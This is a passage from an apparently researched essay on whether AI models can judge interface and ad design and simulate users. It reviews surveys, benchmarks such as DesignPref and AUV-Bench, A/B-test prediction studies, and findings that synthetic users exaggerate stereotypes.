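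Designers in the interview studies keep all evaluative judgment for themselves, but these designers let a model judge effectiveness. That is a large concession, because effectiveness is mainly what the client is paying for. They had a decent reason. One interviewee asked how a woman in her twenties could judge an ad meant for men in their sixties. Without a man of that age to ask, this designer would rather rely on a model that had learned from many people's reactions than on personal taste. Others didn't trust their own sense of what works, so they used the score instead of guessing.

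One of the most experienced designers, who had worked at the company since before AdScoreAI, rejected the division. The designer saw design as adjusting what people see so that the ad works, which makes appearance and effectiveness the same question. The designer had also lost faith in the scores. In a project aimed at women, an image of the Earth exploding scored highly, and so did layouts with hard-to-read text. But the designer conceded that the software had made inexperienced colleagues faster and was good for the company overall.

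The disagreement depends partly on how well the scores predict results, which the interviews can't establish. One designer said that some ads scored above the benchmark but did worse than it once they ran. A few misses prove little, since any forecast of clicks will sometimes be wrong. A useful test would have the software and the sceptical designer each rank the same ads before release, then check both rankings against the clicks. If the designer did no better, the argument that appearance and effectiveness are inseparable might still hold, but it wouldn't support leaving both to the designer.

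Designers at the company using AdScoreAI could also defend a design choice by citing the AI, although Shukla and colleagues found practitioners arguing that "the AI suggested it" is a weak defence. When the sales team asked why an ad used a particular image, designers could answer that it had a winning score, and even the sceptic did so. Two designers were uneasy about this. One thought the AI was doing some of the thinking that designers ought to do, and the other thought designers were worse off if they couldn't explain their choices. But the sales team wanted to hear that the ad would perform, and a score was a better answer to that than an explanation of the design intent.

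People still made the most consequential judgments in this system, but most of the designers had no part in them. Someone decided that clicks and similar responses would measure a good ad, that each new ad must beat the current best one, and that the company would produce many ads quickly rather than a few slowly (a policy older than the software). The same could happen at an airline that used a model to predict how many passengers would finish rebooking on a given screen without phoning. Its designers could choose freely among high-scoring screens, but whoever chose the score would already have decided that the screen's purpose was to cut phone calls. A family rebooked onto two separate planes might finish without phoning and count as a success.

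The interviews probably make the arrangement look smoother than it was. Most of the research team, including both interviewers, worked for the parent company that develops AdScoreAI, and a manager helped choose the interviewees. Ogawa and colleagues acknowledge that designers who couldn't bear the system may already have left. Online advertising is also an unusual kind of design because its results are easy to count. No comparable number is available to train on when the aim is a brand that people will still respect in ten years.

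### When low use is a matter of principle

The AdScoreAI designers had to use the software, so their use of it doesn't show that they agreed with it. Likewise, low use only suggests that designers objected on principle if they had a tool that did the job well and were free to use it. Few of the people in the surveys were in that position.

Lack of access to AI tools explains little by itself, since fewer than 1% of Nielsen Norman Group's respondents had none at work. Restrictions matter more, because 59% could use only an approved set of tools, another 10% had locked-down versions, and just 12% could use virtually anything. The barriers respondents named most often were output quality (54%) and data privacy and security (50%), and only 9% reported none. Privacy may help explain why respondents used AI least in work with users, since a recorded interview contains personal information. In a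 survey, a team whose company forbids uploading recordings will look much like a team that believes it should listen to users itself.

The use of agentic tools also varied with the kind of employer:

| Organisation | Respondents using agentic AI |
|---|---|
| Nonprofits | 36% |
| Government organisations | 42% |
| Freelancers | 57% |
| Agencies and consultancies | 61% |
| Enterprises (large companies) | 69% |
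| Small and mid-sized businesses | 75% |
| Startups | 85% |

Rules and budgets probably explain more of the gap in AI use between government and startups than designers' attachment to human judgment does, though people who choose public service may be somewhat more cautious. Freelancers have no employer to restrict them, but they use AI less than designers at enterprises, perhaps because they pay for their own tools. In Tajarmakan and Hojjati Emami's wider survey of 443 designers, cost was the barrier that AI users mentioned most (37.6%).

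Weak tools are the best explanation for the drop in AI use in the develop phase. Of the 21 UX/UI designers who used AI in exactly three phases, 11 skipped develop and used it again in deliver. Designers who wanted to keep the final judgment for themselves would be more likely to use AI in develop and skip it in deliver. Of the 43 UX/UI designers who used AI in deliver, 39 named ChatGPT, which suggests that they used AI for writing and not for designing screens. Similarly, in an earlier study that Tajarmakan and Hojjati Emami cite, twelve UX practitioners who used ChatGPT for four to six weeks found it helpful for guidelines and user profiles but weak at prototyping.

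Industrial designers' low use of AI has a similar explanation. Fewer of them had adopted it (73.9%, against about 88% in the other two groups), but the gap was no longer statistically significant once Tajarmakan and Hojjati Emami controlled for country and for whether the project was physical or digital. Role and project type overlap too much to separate fully, since only one UX/UI designer in the sample was working on a physical product. Still, AI tools have been weakest at three-dimensional modelling, so industrial designers working on physical products had less to gain from them, whatever their views about judgment.

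Designer Fund's *AI in Design 2026* (2026), a survey of more than 900 designers run with the investment firm Foundation Capital, reports that the share using AI every week for design tasks rose from 54% to 91% in a year. Half of the designers had released AI-generated code in a working product. Output quality was the most important factor in whether a tool became part of their routine. Better tools shouldn't have made this much difference if principle had been keeping designers from making things with AI. However, the survey was run by investors in technology companies, who probably reach keener users than Tajarmakan and Hojjati Emami did. Some of the growth may also be involuntary, as 73% of the designers felt rising expectations about output, quality and speed.

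Nielsen Norman Group's results also show pressure to use AI. Respondents rated their feelings about AI at work at 3.57 out of 5 on average. Of those who chose to comment, 69% said something negative, often about being told to use AI or about unreliable output. A designer who generates screens because a manager tracks AI use may hold the same view of human judgment as a colleague who refuses.

Ethical concerns don't separate AI users from non-users either. In the survey of 443 designers, 23.4% of users and 22.6% of non-users named them as a barrier. Such concerns may still shape how people use AI, in ways that a yes-or-no question misses. The best evidence that designers keep some steps on principle would come from watching which ones they still do themselves when they have good tools, enough time and no instructions to use or avoid AI. The data artists observed by Ma and colleagues came closest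 to those conditions, and they chose the idea themselves.

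## Can AI judge whether a design is good?

Watching designers work shows which decisions they keep for themselves, but not whether they make those decisions better than software would. Many designers believe they are better at judging designs. Researchers have tested this by comparing AI's choices with designers' choices, and sometimes by comparing both with what users later did. Comparing AI with designers is easier, but the results mean little without knowing how often designers agree with one another.

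### How far designers agree

Peng, Bigham and Wu (2025) measured that agreement in *DesignPref*. They used GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to generate 400 mobile screens, four for each of 100 written descriptions. Pairing the screens that shared a description gave 600 pairs. Twenty designers, with at least a year of professional experience in interface design, each judged all 600 pairs. They had to choose the better screen and say whether it was much better, and they could not call a tie.

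On average, two designers picked the same screen 62.4% of the time. That figure flatters them, because two people tossing coins would agree half the time. Agreement beyond chance corrects for this by asking how much of the distance between guessing and full agreement the raters covered:

(0.624 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.248

A score of 0 means that the designers agreed no more often than they would have by guessing, and 1 means that they always agreed. They scored about 0.25. When Peng and colleagues also counted whether designers agreed on how much better a screen was, the score fell to about 0.11.

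Thirteen of the designers later explained their choices on 106 pairs that had split the group almost evenly. Some liked calm screens with few options, while others wanted more information in one view. Some found light colours trustworthy, and others found dark ones premium. They also disagreed about whether large pictures add warmth or get in the way, and whether a screen should push one action or show several. Some of these are differences of taste, but others may be unanswered questions about users. Designers who disagree about whether the rebooking screen should show one flight or eight, for example, could settle it by watching passengers use both.

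Agreement also depended on the type of screen. Designers agreed on 72% of choices between forms, but on only 54% to 57% between login screens, camera screens, media players and pages of legal terms. Peng and colleagues suggest that designers agree more easily on structured layouts with one clear main action. A form has an obvious purpose, so almost everyone counts a confusing label or a hidden "submit" button against it. Login screens have an obvious purpose too, but they are so simple that most versions probably serve it, so designers choose on style. The forms may also have differed more in quality, since designers called one screen "much better" more often on the types where they agreed more.

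"Good" is therefore partly personal, and Peng and colleagues tested whether software could learn the personal part. They started from UIClip, a small model that scores screenshots, and trained a separate copy on each designer's choices. Each copy predicted its designer's choices on new screens 60.2% of the time. A copy trained on the choices of all 20 designers, with 20 times as many examples, was right 57.5% of the time. Pooling the choices averages out the differences between designers. If half the group prefers dark screens and half prefers light ones, the pooled model learns that colour doesn't matter, which is wrong for nearly everyone.

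The gain is less than three points, but it suggests that some of the disagreement comes from stable taste, because designers' earlier choices wouldn't help predict their later ones if they picked at random. Some of the disagreement may still come from indecision. Designers occasionally changed their answers while deciding, and none of them judged the same pair twice.

A colleague's choice predicts a designer's choice 62.4% of the time, so AI that did equally well would match a designer's choices as often as other designers do. GPT-5, with no examples to learn from, reached 57.7%, slightly worse than a colleague.

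More recent models have scored higher on a different test. *FigmaEval* (Huang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 84 design jobs in Figma and had three AI judges score the results. Professional designers also compared the results, without knowing which model had made each one, and the AI scores favoured the design they preferred in 76.6% of comparisons. The judges (Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) are newer than GPT-5, which may explain part of the improvement. But the choices were probably also easier, because the eleven competing models differed widely in quality. Designers preferred the strongest model's work 78% of the time and the weakest model's 14% of the time. The result therefore doesn't show that AI now predicts designers' preferences better than other designers do.

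### Scoring a page, finding its faults and fixing them

Picking the better of two screens is a small part of a good critic's job. A designer who rejects a rebooking screen should also be able to say what is wrong with it and how to fix it. *AUV-Bench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on four tasks (scoring, diagnosis, repair and generation) using a shared collection of 1,395 web pages. The results here are for the seven leading general models, because the other five, which were small or specialised, did far worse on most tasks.

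For the scoring task, three professional designers rated each page from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including colour, layout and wording. The models rated the same pages, and Deng and colleagues compared each model's ranking of the pages with the ranking by designers' average scores. The leading models' rank correlations with the designers were between 0.50 and 0.57, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

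That sounds mediocre, but the designers didn't agree closely either. Their agreement beyond chance averaged 0.37, even though they had all studied the same scoring guide and 40 example pages. Deng and colleagues didn't report how well an additional designer would have matched the average, but their reliability figures allow a rough estimate. On a scale where 1 means no random error, one designer's rating had a reliability of about 0.37 and the average of three had 0.64. The expected correlation between a single designer and the average of three others is the square root of the product:

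√(0.37 × 0.64) ≈ 0.49

On this estimate, the leading models come about as close to the designers' shared opinion as one more designer would. The comparison is slightly unfair to people, because each model rated every page, while different pages were rated by different designers, some stricter than others.

The models were better at ranking pages than at scoring them. Their ratings missed the designers' average by 0.8 to 1.25 points on a scale that spans four points. In a separate test, GPT-5.4 rated pages 0.8 points too high on average, so a draft that a chatbot rates 4 may be one that designers would rate 3.

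Deng and colleagues also deliberately damaged 660 of the pages with 13 kinds of fault, such as changing the size of one heading among several equal ones, pushing an element out of line, or giving one button a different colour from its neighbours. Qwen3.7-Plus gave 83.5% of the damaged pages exactly the same overall score as before, and Qwen3.8-Max did so for 86.4%. Yet Qwen3.7-Plus had tied for the best match with designers in the scoring task. A model can apparently rank whole pages much as designers do even though adding a specific fault usually doesn't change its score.

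This doesn't prove that designers would have done better, because they rated only the undamaged pages. Most of the faults were small and a five-point scale is coarse, so a designer might also give the same 4 to a page with one crooked button. But the result is a warning to any team that wants to use AI scores to detect faults. If someone accidentally shrinks the refund link on the rebooking screen, the score probably won't change.

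In the diagnosis task, the models saw the original and the damaged version of a page together, in random order. They had to pick out the damaged one, name the types of fault from a list of five and mark every affected place. Claude Opus 5 picked the damaged version 91% of the time, but got all three steps right for only 24.7% of pages, the best result. GPT-5.6 Sol came second with 19.4%, and four of the seven leading models scored below 10%.

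The 24.7% comes from a strict measure, since one missed fault or one false alarm fails the whole page. Claude Opus 5 got 37.4% of pages with a single fault completely right, 13.9% of those with two or three, and 1.7% of those with four to six. To mark a fault's place, a model had to draw a box that overlapped closely enough with the correct one, so some failures reflect imprecise boxes more than poor judgment. No designer attempted the task, so the figure shows that the models are far from perfect at finding faults, but not that they are worse than people. Designers would probably spot a misaligned button quickly, but they might well overlook a heading that is slightly too bold.

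In the repair task, each model received the damaged page, its code and the model's own diagnosis, and had to correct the page. A repair counted only if it fixed every fault, kept the content and left the rest of the page alone. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 75.6% of pages, and the weakest of the leading models on 34.2%.

A model can fix three times as many pages as it can fully diagnose. One possible reason is that a repair doesn't require a correct diagnosis. Another is that the fault is often visible in the code. If five headings are set at 16 pixels and one at 19, a model can spot the mismatch without seeing the page. Deng and colleagues tested this second explanation by removing the screenshots. Qwen3.7-Plus's repair score fell by only one percentage point and Kimi-K3's by 3.5, though Qwen3.8-Max's fell from 54.7% to 25.3%. For some models, then, the repair score largely measures how well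 they proofread code, which is a useful skill but different from judging how a design looks.

In cases where the model had correctly identified the damaged page and the types of fault, having that diagnosis raised the repair rate by 9 to 24 points in the three models examined. After a wrong diagnosis, Kimi-K3 did 17.5 points worse than with no diagnosis. Tools that critique a design and then revise it, such as Google's Stitch, could also produce worse revisions when the critique is wrong.

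All these faults had a known right answer, so software could check the repairs. None of them resembled the choices that designers disagreed about in Peng and colleagues' study, such as whether a screen should be calm or dense. The repair results can't show how a model would handle those choices.

In the fourth task, generation, the models built a page from a written brief. An AI judge evaluated the pages, and Deng and colleagues adjusted its scores to match the designers' rating habits. The best models won almost 80% of their comparisons with the others, but the leading seven averaged only 2.8 to 3.2 out of 5. The win rates were high partly because several of the other models were weak. The adjustment probably also held down the top scores, because it replaces each AI score with the average score designers gave to pages with that AI score. Designers rarely agree enough for that average to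 reach 5, so even an excellent page would be unlikely to get a top mark.

### Checking the choices against what users did

Designers could also agree with each other and still be wrong about what works for passengers. Companies often settle such questions without relying on anyone's taste by running an A/B test, which randomly shows each visitor one of two versions of a page and compares how many in each group buy, sign up or click.

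*The Judge Knows When It Knows* (Dooskin, 2026) tested both people and AI on past A/B tests. Fifteen practitioners, each with at least two years' experience of running such tests, looked at 50 pairs of web pages and tried to pick the version that had won. They were right 48.5% of the time, slightly below chance. Their most confident picks were right 49.3% of the time, and a majority vote of all 15 was right on 24 of the 50 pairs. Yet their agreement with one another beyond chance was 0.53, about twice that of the designers in Peng and colleagues' study. They shared beliefs about what works on a web page, but those beliefs did not help them pick the winners in this set.

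The AI did little better. Gemini 3 Flash judged screenshots from 330 tests in the same library, and its agreement with the results, corrected for chance, was 0.14. On the half of the tests with statistically reliable winners, it was 0.11, with a margin of error that included zero. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a more expensive model, was no better. The AI judges also agreed with one another (0.74 to 0.88) far more than with the results, as the practitioners had. Dooskin's explanation is that people and models have absorbed the same folk wisdom about what should win.

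Dooskin reports agreement beyond chance because plain accuracy would mislead here. The new version had won in 76% of the tests in this library, so a judge who always picked it would be right about three times out of four without looking at the designs. When vendors advertise high accuracy on such collections, their tools may be doing little more than this.

The human result calls for some caution. The 15 were specialists in testing web pages, not necessarily designers, and they worked from screenshots, without the knowledge of customers and business that a designer on the project would have. With 50 pairs, the margin of error is also wide enough to hide a modest amount of skill. Dooskin works for Squoosh, a company that sells AI predictions of A/B tests, so he has a reason to make human judgment look weak, though most of what he published counts against the company's product. He also cites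 an older survey with a similar result. More than 200 practitioners tried to predict eight real A/B tests, with a prize for getting six right. They averaged 2.3, about what guessing would give, and nobody won.

Another weakness of general models as judges is that their choice can depend on the order of the pictures. Jeon (2026), in *Do MLLMs Capture How Interfaces Guide User Behavior?*, built a benchmark from pairs of designs with known A/B winners and concluded that models had a limited understanding of how design affects behaviour. Bougie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *PerceptUI*, tested GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 on the benchmark's 300 pairs, showing each pair in both orders. GPT-5 found the winner 90% of the time when it came second and 34% of the time when it came first, so it mostly chose the second picture. GPT-5 was right in both orders for only 31% of pairs and Claude Opus 4.6 for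 26%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

Both models have successors, but the problem hasn't gone away entirely. In a November 2026 test, Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the same answer in both orders for only 53% of pairs. A designer who asks a chatbot to choose between two screens can guard against this by asking again with the order reversed and ignoring any answer that changes.

Some newer methods have done much better by imitating users instead of judging like an expert. In the Amazon study *Data-Driven Persona-Conditioned Agents for A/B Test Simulation* (Benomar, Perelli and colleagues, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 played 935 shoppers whose profiles came from records of real customers' behaviour. The simulated shoppers picked the better version in 15 of 20 tests that measured clicks and 16 of 20 that measured subscriptions.

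Accuracy depended mostly on how the simulated shoppers were asked. The method was right in 40% to 45% of tests when each shopper saw one version at a time, and in 75% to 80% when each saw both versions side by side and rated them. Similarly, the models tested by Deng and colleagues gave pages the same score after they were damaged, but could often identify the damaged page when they saw both versions. The Amazon figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because Benomar and colleagues left out tests with unclear results and chose the best way of asking on the same 40 tests they used to report its accuracy. With 20 tests of each kind, a few lucky guesses would also change the percentages noticeably.

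The strongest result again comes from Squoosh. *Squoosh Bench* (Pasula, Dramiga and colleagues, 2026) tested UX-1, a model trained on recordings of how people browse websites. UX-1 simulated 1,000 shoppers on each version of a page and predicted whether the old version would win, the new one would win, or the test would be inconclusive. It was right on 267 of 318 past tests (84%). Three general models were right on 51% to 62%, and always predicting a win for the new version would have been right on 43%.

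| System | Correct out of 318 |
|---|---|
| UX-1, trained on browsing records | 267 (84%) |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 196 (62%) |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 187 (59%) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 162 (51%) |
| Always betting on the new version | 137 (43%) |

UX-1 predicted that the new version would win in 126 tests, and it did in 118 of them. Another 19 new versions also won, so a team that relied entirely on the model would have rejected about one in seven of the winning versions. The company ran this evaluation on its own product, using private data from its partners, and it doesn't know how many of the websites also appear in UX-1's training data. If many do, the predictions may partly reflect visitor behaviour already in that data. A convincing test would record the predictions before the experiments begin, on sites that weren't in the training data.

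If UX-1 holds up under those conditions, it will have done something that Dooskin's practitioners could not. Even then, we wouldn't know whether the winning designs are good, because an A/B test, like the Japanese advertising company's scores, measures only what a company chose to count.

### Writing taste down

Since general models are uneven judges, researchers have tried to teach them what designers know. The obvious way is to write it down as rules. Together with three senior designers, Deng and colleagues drew up a guide, and parts of it are precise enough for a program to check:

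- Text of normal size needs a contrast of at least 4.5 to 1 with its background.
- Gaps between elements should be 4, 12 or a multiple of 8 pixels.
- An application should use at most five sizes of type.
- The main, secondary and accent colours should cover about 60%, 30% and 10% of the page.

Rules of this kind catch real mistakes, and the contrast rule protects people with poor sight. But a page can satisfy all four and still be dull or confusing. For the rest, the guide uses a rubric, a description of what each score means. The top score for colour requires a "mature and harmonious palette". Whoever applies the rubric still has to decide what is harmonious, which is the judgment the rubric was supposed to make precise. This may be why designers who had studied it agreed only moderately.

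Rubrics can still be useful without settling every dispute. The AI judges in Huang and colleagues' study used 22 written criteria worth 53 points, such as whether users can find the key actions, whether related items sit together and whether the layers in the design file have sensible names. The designers they were compared with could weigh the designs however they liked, yet the AI judges and the designers agreed about three times out of four. A checklist therefore seems to capture much of what makes designers prefer a strong design to a weak one. But the choice of key actions comes from the brief, not the checklist. If the airline's brief names the voucher, a screen could score well with the refund tucked away at the bottom.

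Another approach is to let designers show what they mean. Wu, Swearngin and colleagues (2025), in *Improving User Interface Generation Models from Designer Feedback*, recruited 21 designers at Apple with two to more than 30 years' experience. The designers gave feedback on AI-made screens by ranking two screens, writing comments, drawing notes directly on a screen, or opening the file and improving it themselves. Software turned the comments and drawn notes into revised screens. Six researchers then chose the better screen from each pair they were shown, without knowing which one the designer had favoured or improved.

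| Type of feedback | Screens or pairs | Researchers chose the same screen |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking two screens | 1,063 | 49.2% |
| Written comments | 152 | 57.3% |
| Notes drawn on the screen | 181 | 63.6% |
| The designer's own revision | 64 | 76.1% |

The researchers matched the designers' rankings no more often than chance, partly because the team had already removed the worst screens, leaving only close calls. They recognised the designers' own revisions as improvements three times out of four. A revision can be compared with the original, and it is easier to see that a fault has gone than to choose between two screens with different faults. Comparing a revision with the original is also closer to how designers work. Suppose the total price on a checkout page is hard to find. One designer might make it bold and another might move it. Both versions improve on the original, but the designers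 might disagree about which is better.

Wu and colleagues then used each kind of feedback to train models that generate screens. The 1,063 rankings didn't help, but the 64 revisions and the 181 annotated screens did. The annotated screens worked best, perhaps because there were about three times as many of them as revisions. With that feedback, the open model Qwen3-Coder made screens that the same six researchers, who didn't know which model had made what, preferred to those of GPT-5, a much larger model. The designers all worked for Apple, so the training may have taught the model Apple's taste more than good design in general.

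In similar work on graphic design, An, Sun and colleagues (2026) built training data that links abstract qualities to the regions of a design where they appear (*Can Vision-Language Models Assess Graphic Design Aesthetics?*).

### Tacit knowledge or a learnable skill?

These results leave room for two views of design judgment. One is that it depends on context and is tacit, meaning that people have it without being able to state it. The data artists who knew by gut feeling when a piece was finished fit this view, as do the designers who gave different scores using the same rubric. Wu and colleagues themselves write that much of what makes an interface good lies in tacit knowledge, and they consider rubrics too rigid for something so subjective.

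The other view is that judgment is a skill software can learn from enough good examples. The same study by Wu and colleagues supports this, since 181 annotated screens were enough to improve every model they tried. Bougie and colleagues also trained a model on people's recorded answers, along with AI-written explanations of why each person would have chosen that answer over the others. On pairs of screens that designers had rated for quality, it picked the better one 79% of the time, compared with 55% for GPT-5. On the A/B-tested pairs, it was right in both orders 44% of the time, compared with 31% for GPT-5, which is a clear improvement but still a poor basis for choosing a design.

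The two views conflict less than they seem to, because tacit knowledge can be learned even though it is hard to write down. Junior designers acquire it by having their work corrected, which is roughly what Wu and colleagues did with their models. A designer who says "I can't explain it, I just see it" has given a good reason to doubt rubrics, but software might still learn to make the same judgment.

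The stronger objection is that models lack context. Training on screenshots can't teach a model what the screenshots leave out, such as the passenger's toddler and 4% battery. Dooskin's practitioners also saw only the pages, so they lacked that context too. A team can describe the circumstances to a model, and the Amazon study did something similar with its customer profiles, but somebody has to know them first. Anyone who has spent time at the gate, whether a designer or a gate agent, has a real advantage over a model that hasn't been told about it.

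Judgment is also partly personal. When two versions of a screen work equally well and designers split evenly between them, there is no right answer. The airline may still want one person to choose, so that its app, website and airport screens look as if they belong together. Software trained on that person's past choices might do this tolerably well, but the airline would still have to decide whose taste the software should follow, and accuracy figures won't help with that.

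## Does understanding users still take a person?

All 20 designers whom Li and colleagues interviewed in 2023 said that designers have a special empathy for users, and respondents to Nielsen Norman Group's October 2026 survey used AI least in their work with users. But designers use the word "empathy" for several abilities. They have to infer people's needs from what they say and predict what people will do with a screen that doesn't exist yet. They also have to choose the right strangers to spend time with, win their trust and notice what they leave out.

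Software can now identify users' needs in written comments about as well as professionals do. It is much worse at predicting how particular people will behave, although designers haven't shown they are good at this either.

### Finding the need behind a complaint

Customers rarely tell a company what they need. They complain, or they ask for a feature. One toothbrush buyer was annoyed that a new model lacked the old one's 30-second timer. An analyst at a market research firm restated this complaint as what market researchers call a customer need, in this case to know how long to spend on each step of brushing. A timer is one way to meet that need, but a light or a vibration might work better, and a company that writes down "wants a timer" may never consider them. Writing a customer need takes training, because the analyst has to go beyond what the customer said without making anything up.

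Timoshenko, Mao and Hauser (2026), in *Transforming the Voice of the Customer*, tested whether a language model could learn to identify customer needs from what customers say. They fine-tuned Vicuna 13B, an open model from 2023 that is small by current standards, continuing its training on examples of this one task. A firm with more than 35 years' experience of such studies supplied 1,549 customer remarks from ten product categories, including hearing aids and lawn equipment, each paired with the need its analysts had drawn from it. Timoshenko and colleagues used 80% of these pairs for training and the rest to check progress. They also mixed in 47 remarks that contained no need, to teach the model to return an empty answer. Too many such remarks make a model miss real needs, and too few make it invent them.

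For the main test they chose wood stain, which wasn't among the ten categories. The firm's analysts had already studied it for a client. Three other professionals from the firm, who had not worked on that project, then read 150 sentences from customer reviews. With each sentence they saw three statements in random order: one by the firm's analysts, one by Vicuna before fine-tuning and one by the fine-tuned version. They didn't know which was which. They judged whether each statement was a proper customer need, whether it was detailed enough to act on and whether it followed from the review, and the majority opinion counted. These are the results for the 90 sentences from which the analysts had originally drawn a need:

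| Judges agreed that the statement | Analysts | Vicuna before fine-tuning | Vicuna after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| is a customer need | 81% | 33% | 92% |
| has enough detail | 94% | 73% | 89% |
| follows from the review | 91% | 90% | 98% |

Across all 150 sentences, the fine-tuned model was better than the analysts at writing proper needs by a small but statistically significant margin, and there was no reliable difference in detail. If anything, the 90 sentences favoured the analysts, because analysts had found something in each of them. The other 60 included 30 that the firm had set aside as uninformative. For 87% of those 30, the judges thought the fine-tuned model's statement followed from the review, so the analysts had probably missed some useful remarks.

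The model could also read more. The analysts had worked from 1,000 sentences, which software had picked out of 14,341 because reading them all would have cost too much, while the fine-tuned model processed the full set. When experienced analysts sorted both sets of needs into 30 themes, the model's needs covered all 30 and the analysts' covered 24. This wasn't an equal test of skill, but a client who wants to know what customers need won't care much about that. Individual analysts also miss needs. In a 1993 study that Timoshenko and colleagues cite, each analyst found on average 54% of the needs that the whole group eventually identified.

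These results are the strongest evidence against the claim that understanding users takes a person, at least where the understanding starts from text. However, the analysts and judges worked for the same firm, so a good statement meant one written the way that firm teaches, and the firm now uses such models in its own projects. The results also depended heavily on fine-tuning. Timoshenko and colleagues found in early checks that ChatGPT-4o wrote need statements much like those of the original Vicuna, and that detailed instructions with ten examples still didn't bring a general model up to the analysts' standard. A designer who pastes 400 complaints into a chatbot is therefore not using the fine-tuned model that did well. Current general models are much stronger and may have closed some of the gap. A research team could also train its own model, because about 600 examples were enough and a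 model with 0.6 billion parameters did as well after training as one with 14 billion.

The fine-tuned model doesn't understand customers in any rich sense. Timoshenko and colleagues gave it the closing line of Dickens's *A Tale of Two Cities*, the last thoughts of a man about to be guillotined, and it returned the customer need "a better rest". When they asked it a simple sum about a list of needs, it turned the question into another customer need. They think the model learned how to transform sentences, rather than knowledge about people. Professionals still accepted its statements of customer needs, so even if real understanding remains human, this part of the work may take less empathy than designers suppose.

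Klein's talk *Human vs. machine*, about Nielsen Norman Group's tests of AI tools for research, is far more negative. A few tools made experienced researchers modestly faster, but the tools invented findings and missed meaningful patterns, and none came close to replacing a researcher. Both accounts could be right, because Timoshenko and colleagues asked for one need from one remark, while a research tool has to find what matters across a whole study.

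Much of the work begins after the needs have been identified. In a project on composite siding for houses, the fine-tuned model produced 3,901 needs from 32 interview transcripts, and the final list had 103. Analysts still remove the duplicates and check the groupings. They also have to decide which needs matter most, which the model can't do. Timoshenko and colleagues report that shortcuts such as counting mentions of a need or looking at star ratings are weak guides to importance and sometimes misleading.

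### Predicting what people will do

A designer who understands a need still has to guess how people will behave in front of a particular screen. Synthetic users are an alternative to relying on the designer's intuition for this.

In a first-click test, one of the simplest usability tests, participants see a picture of a page and a task, such as activating a membership, and click where they would start. For *What Would GPT Click*, published in May 2026, researchers re-ran twelve of these tests with AI models. The original tests came from organisations in fields such as healthcare, transport and public administration, and had 3,431 participants and 45 tasks in total. GPT-4.1 received the same instructions and images as the participants, plus a description of the group it was to simulate, including age, education, personality and relevant experience. It then estimated how many people would click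 each element. Because the model couldn't give accurate positions on the picture, it chose from a list of elements that included everything the real participants had clicked. This gave it more help than a designer would have before running a test.

In 71% of tasks, the element that GPT-4.1's simulated users clicked most was also the most clicked among real people. The overall distribution of clicks differed significantly from the real one in 53% of tasks. Real people as a group clicked nine different elements per task on average, and the simulated group clicked 5.4. In most tasks the model gave nearly all the clicks to a single element, sometimes one that merely shared a word with the task.

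It largely left out people's mistakes. Real participants confused labels that looked alike and clicked banners they expected to lead somewhere. When a page didn't seem to have what they wanted, some clicked the contact link.

Whether 71% is good enough depends on why the team is testing. If the airline only wants to know where most passengers will click first, a synthetic test will usually show this. But the designers already have a view about that, since they chose where to put the "Choose another flight" button. They test mainly to find the one passenger in eight who taps the airline's logo or looks for a phone number. If a simulation left those passengers out, the team would conclude that the screen works.

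Simulating people one by one was worse. When the researchers prompted GPT-4.1 separately for each participant, the simulated people together clicked an average of 1.16 different elements per task, meaning nearly all of them clicked the same thing, whatever their profile. Giving the model more detail about the group made no significant difference to its clicks. GPT-5.2, then OpenAI's newest model, spread its clicks somewhat more widely with reasoning switched on but matched people no better.

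The simulated participants' reasons were even less useful. Some complained about loading speed, although they had been shown only a picture. One task mentioned a family to set the scene, and some simulated participants then praised an unrelated page as family-friendly. Their criticism was mild and general, whereas real people described what they had looked for and when they gave up.

The researchers have ties to UXtweak, which supplied the data and has reason to welcome the result because its platform runs studies with real participants. They also argue that better models won't solve the problem, because models learn from text and don't perceive or remember as people do. One comparison between two models, both of which OpenAI has since replaced, is thin support for that prediction. UX-1 was trained on recordings of people browsing and reportedly succeeded in predicting A/B tests, which also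 counts against the prediction. The researchers deliberately left out such training because teams that turn to simulation usually have no data to train on. That is a fair point about a start-up, but less so about an airline with years of recordings from its own app.

Designers also need to know how groups of users differ, and here simulation can do real harm. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) used real answers from two large surveys: the General Social Survey, which asks Americans about matters such as trust and happiness, and the World Values Survey, which has answers from 63 countries. They gave four AI models, two of Anthropic's Claude models and two of Meta's Llama models, a real respondent's age, sex, education and other characteristics, and asked how that person had answered. For comparison, they built a lookup table that returns the most common answer among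 other people with the same characteristics.

On the American questions, the lookup table was right 58.9% of the time, and the best model equalled it. On the international questions, the table was right 38.8% of the time, while the models were right 17% to 25% of the time when they had to give a single answer. A company that knows its customers' ages and locations, and how some of them answered a question, would do at least as well with a lookup table as with these synthetic users.

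Chen and colleagues then measured how far the models leaned on stereotypes. For each question they calculated how much of the variation in answers a characteristic explains:

share explained = variation between groups / total variation

The share of variation explained by group is 0 if knowing someone's group tells you nothing about their answer, and 1 if everybody in a group answers alike. Political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in confidence in banks among real Americans, and up to 67% among simulated ones. For attitudes to the roles of men and women, they explained about 10% among real Americans and 60% to 69% among simulated ones.

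Part of this may come from how Chen and colleagues asked. A model asked for the most likely answer for each person will tend to give the same answer for everyone with a similar profile, and that alone makes groups look uniform. But the models also exaggerated when they gave a probability for every possible answer, so the wording of the request can't be the whole explanation. The more capable Claude Sonnet 4.6 exaggerated more than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Chen and colleagues didn't test the models released later in 2026, or models trained on survey data.

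If the airline asks synthetic passengers who wants to rebook by phone, it may well find that older people do and younger people don't, with a much sharper split than real passengers would show. When Chen and colleagues estimated the differences between groups from Claude Sonnet 4.6's single answers, the typical gap on the American questions was 2.3 times the real one. In half the cases, the model also got wrong which group had the strongest views. A designer who relied on these answers would build a screen for a caricature of old people, which is roughly the mistake that empathy is supposed to prevent.

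The models did come close to reproducing the overall national distribution of answers when Chen and colleagues asked them for probabilities and combined their responses. The American results scored between 0.011 and 0.023 on a measure where 0 means identical distributions and 1 means no overlap.

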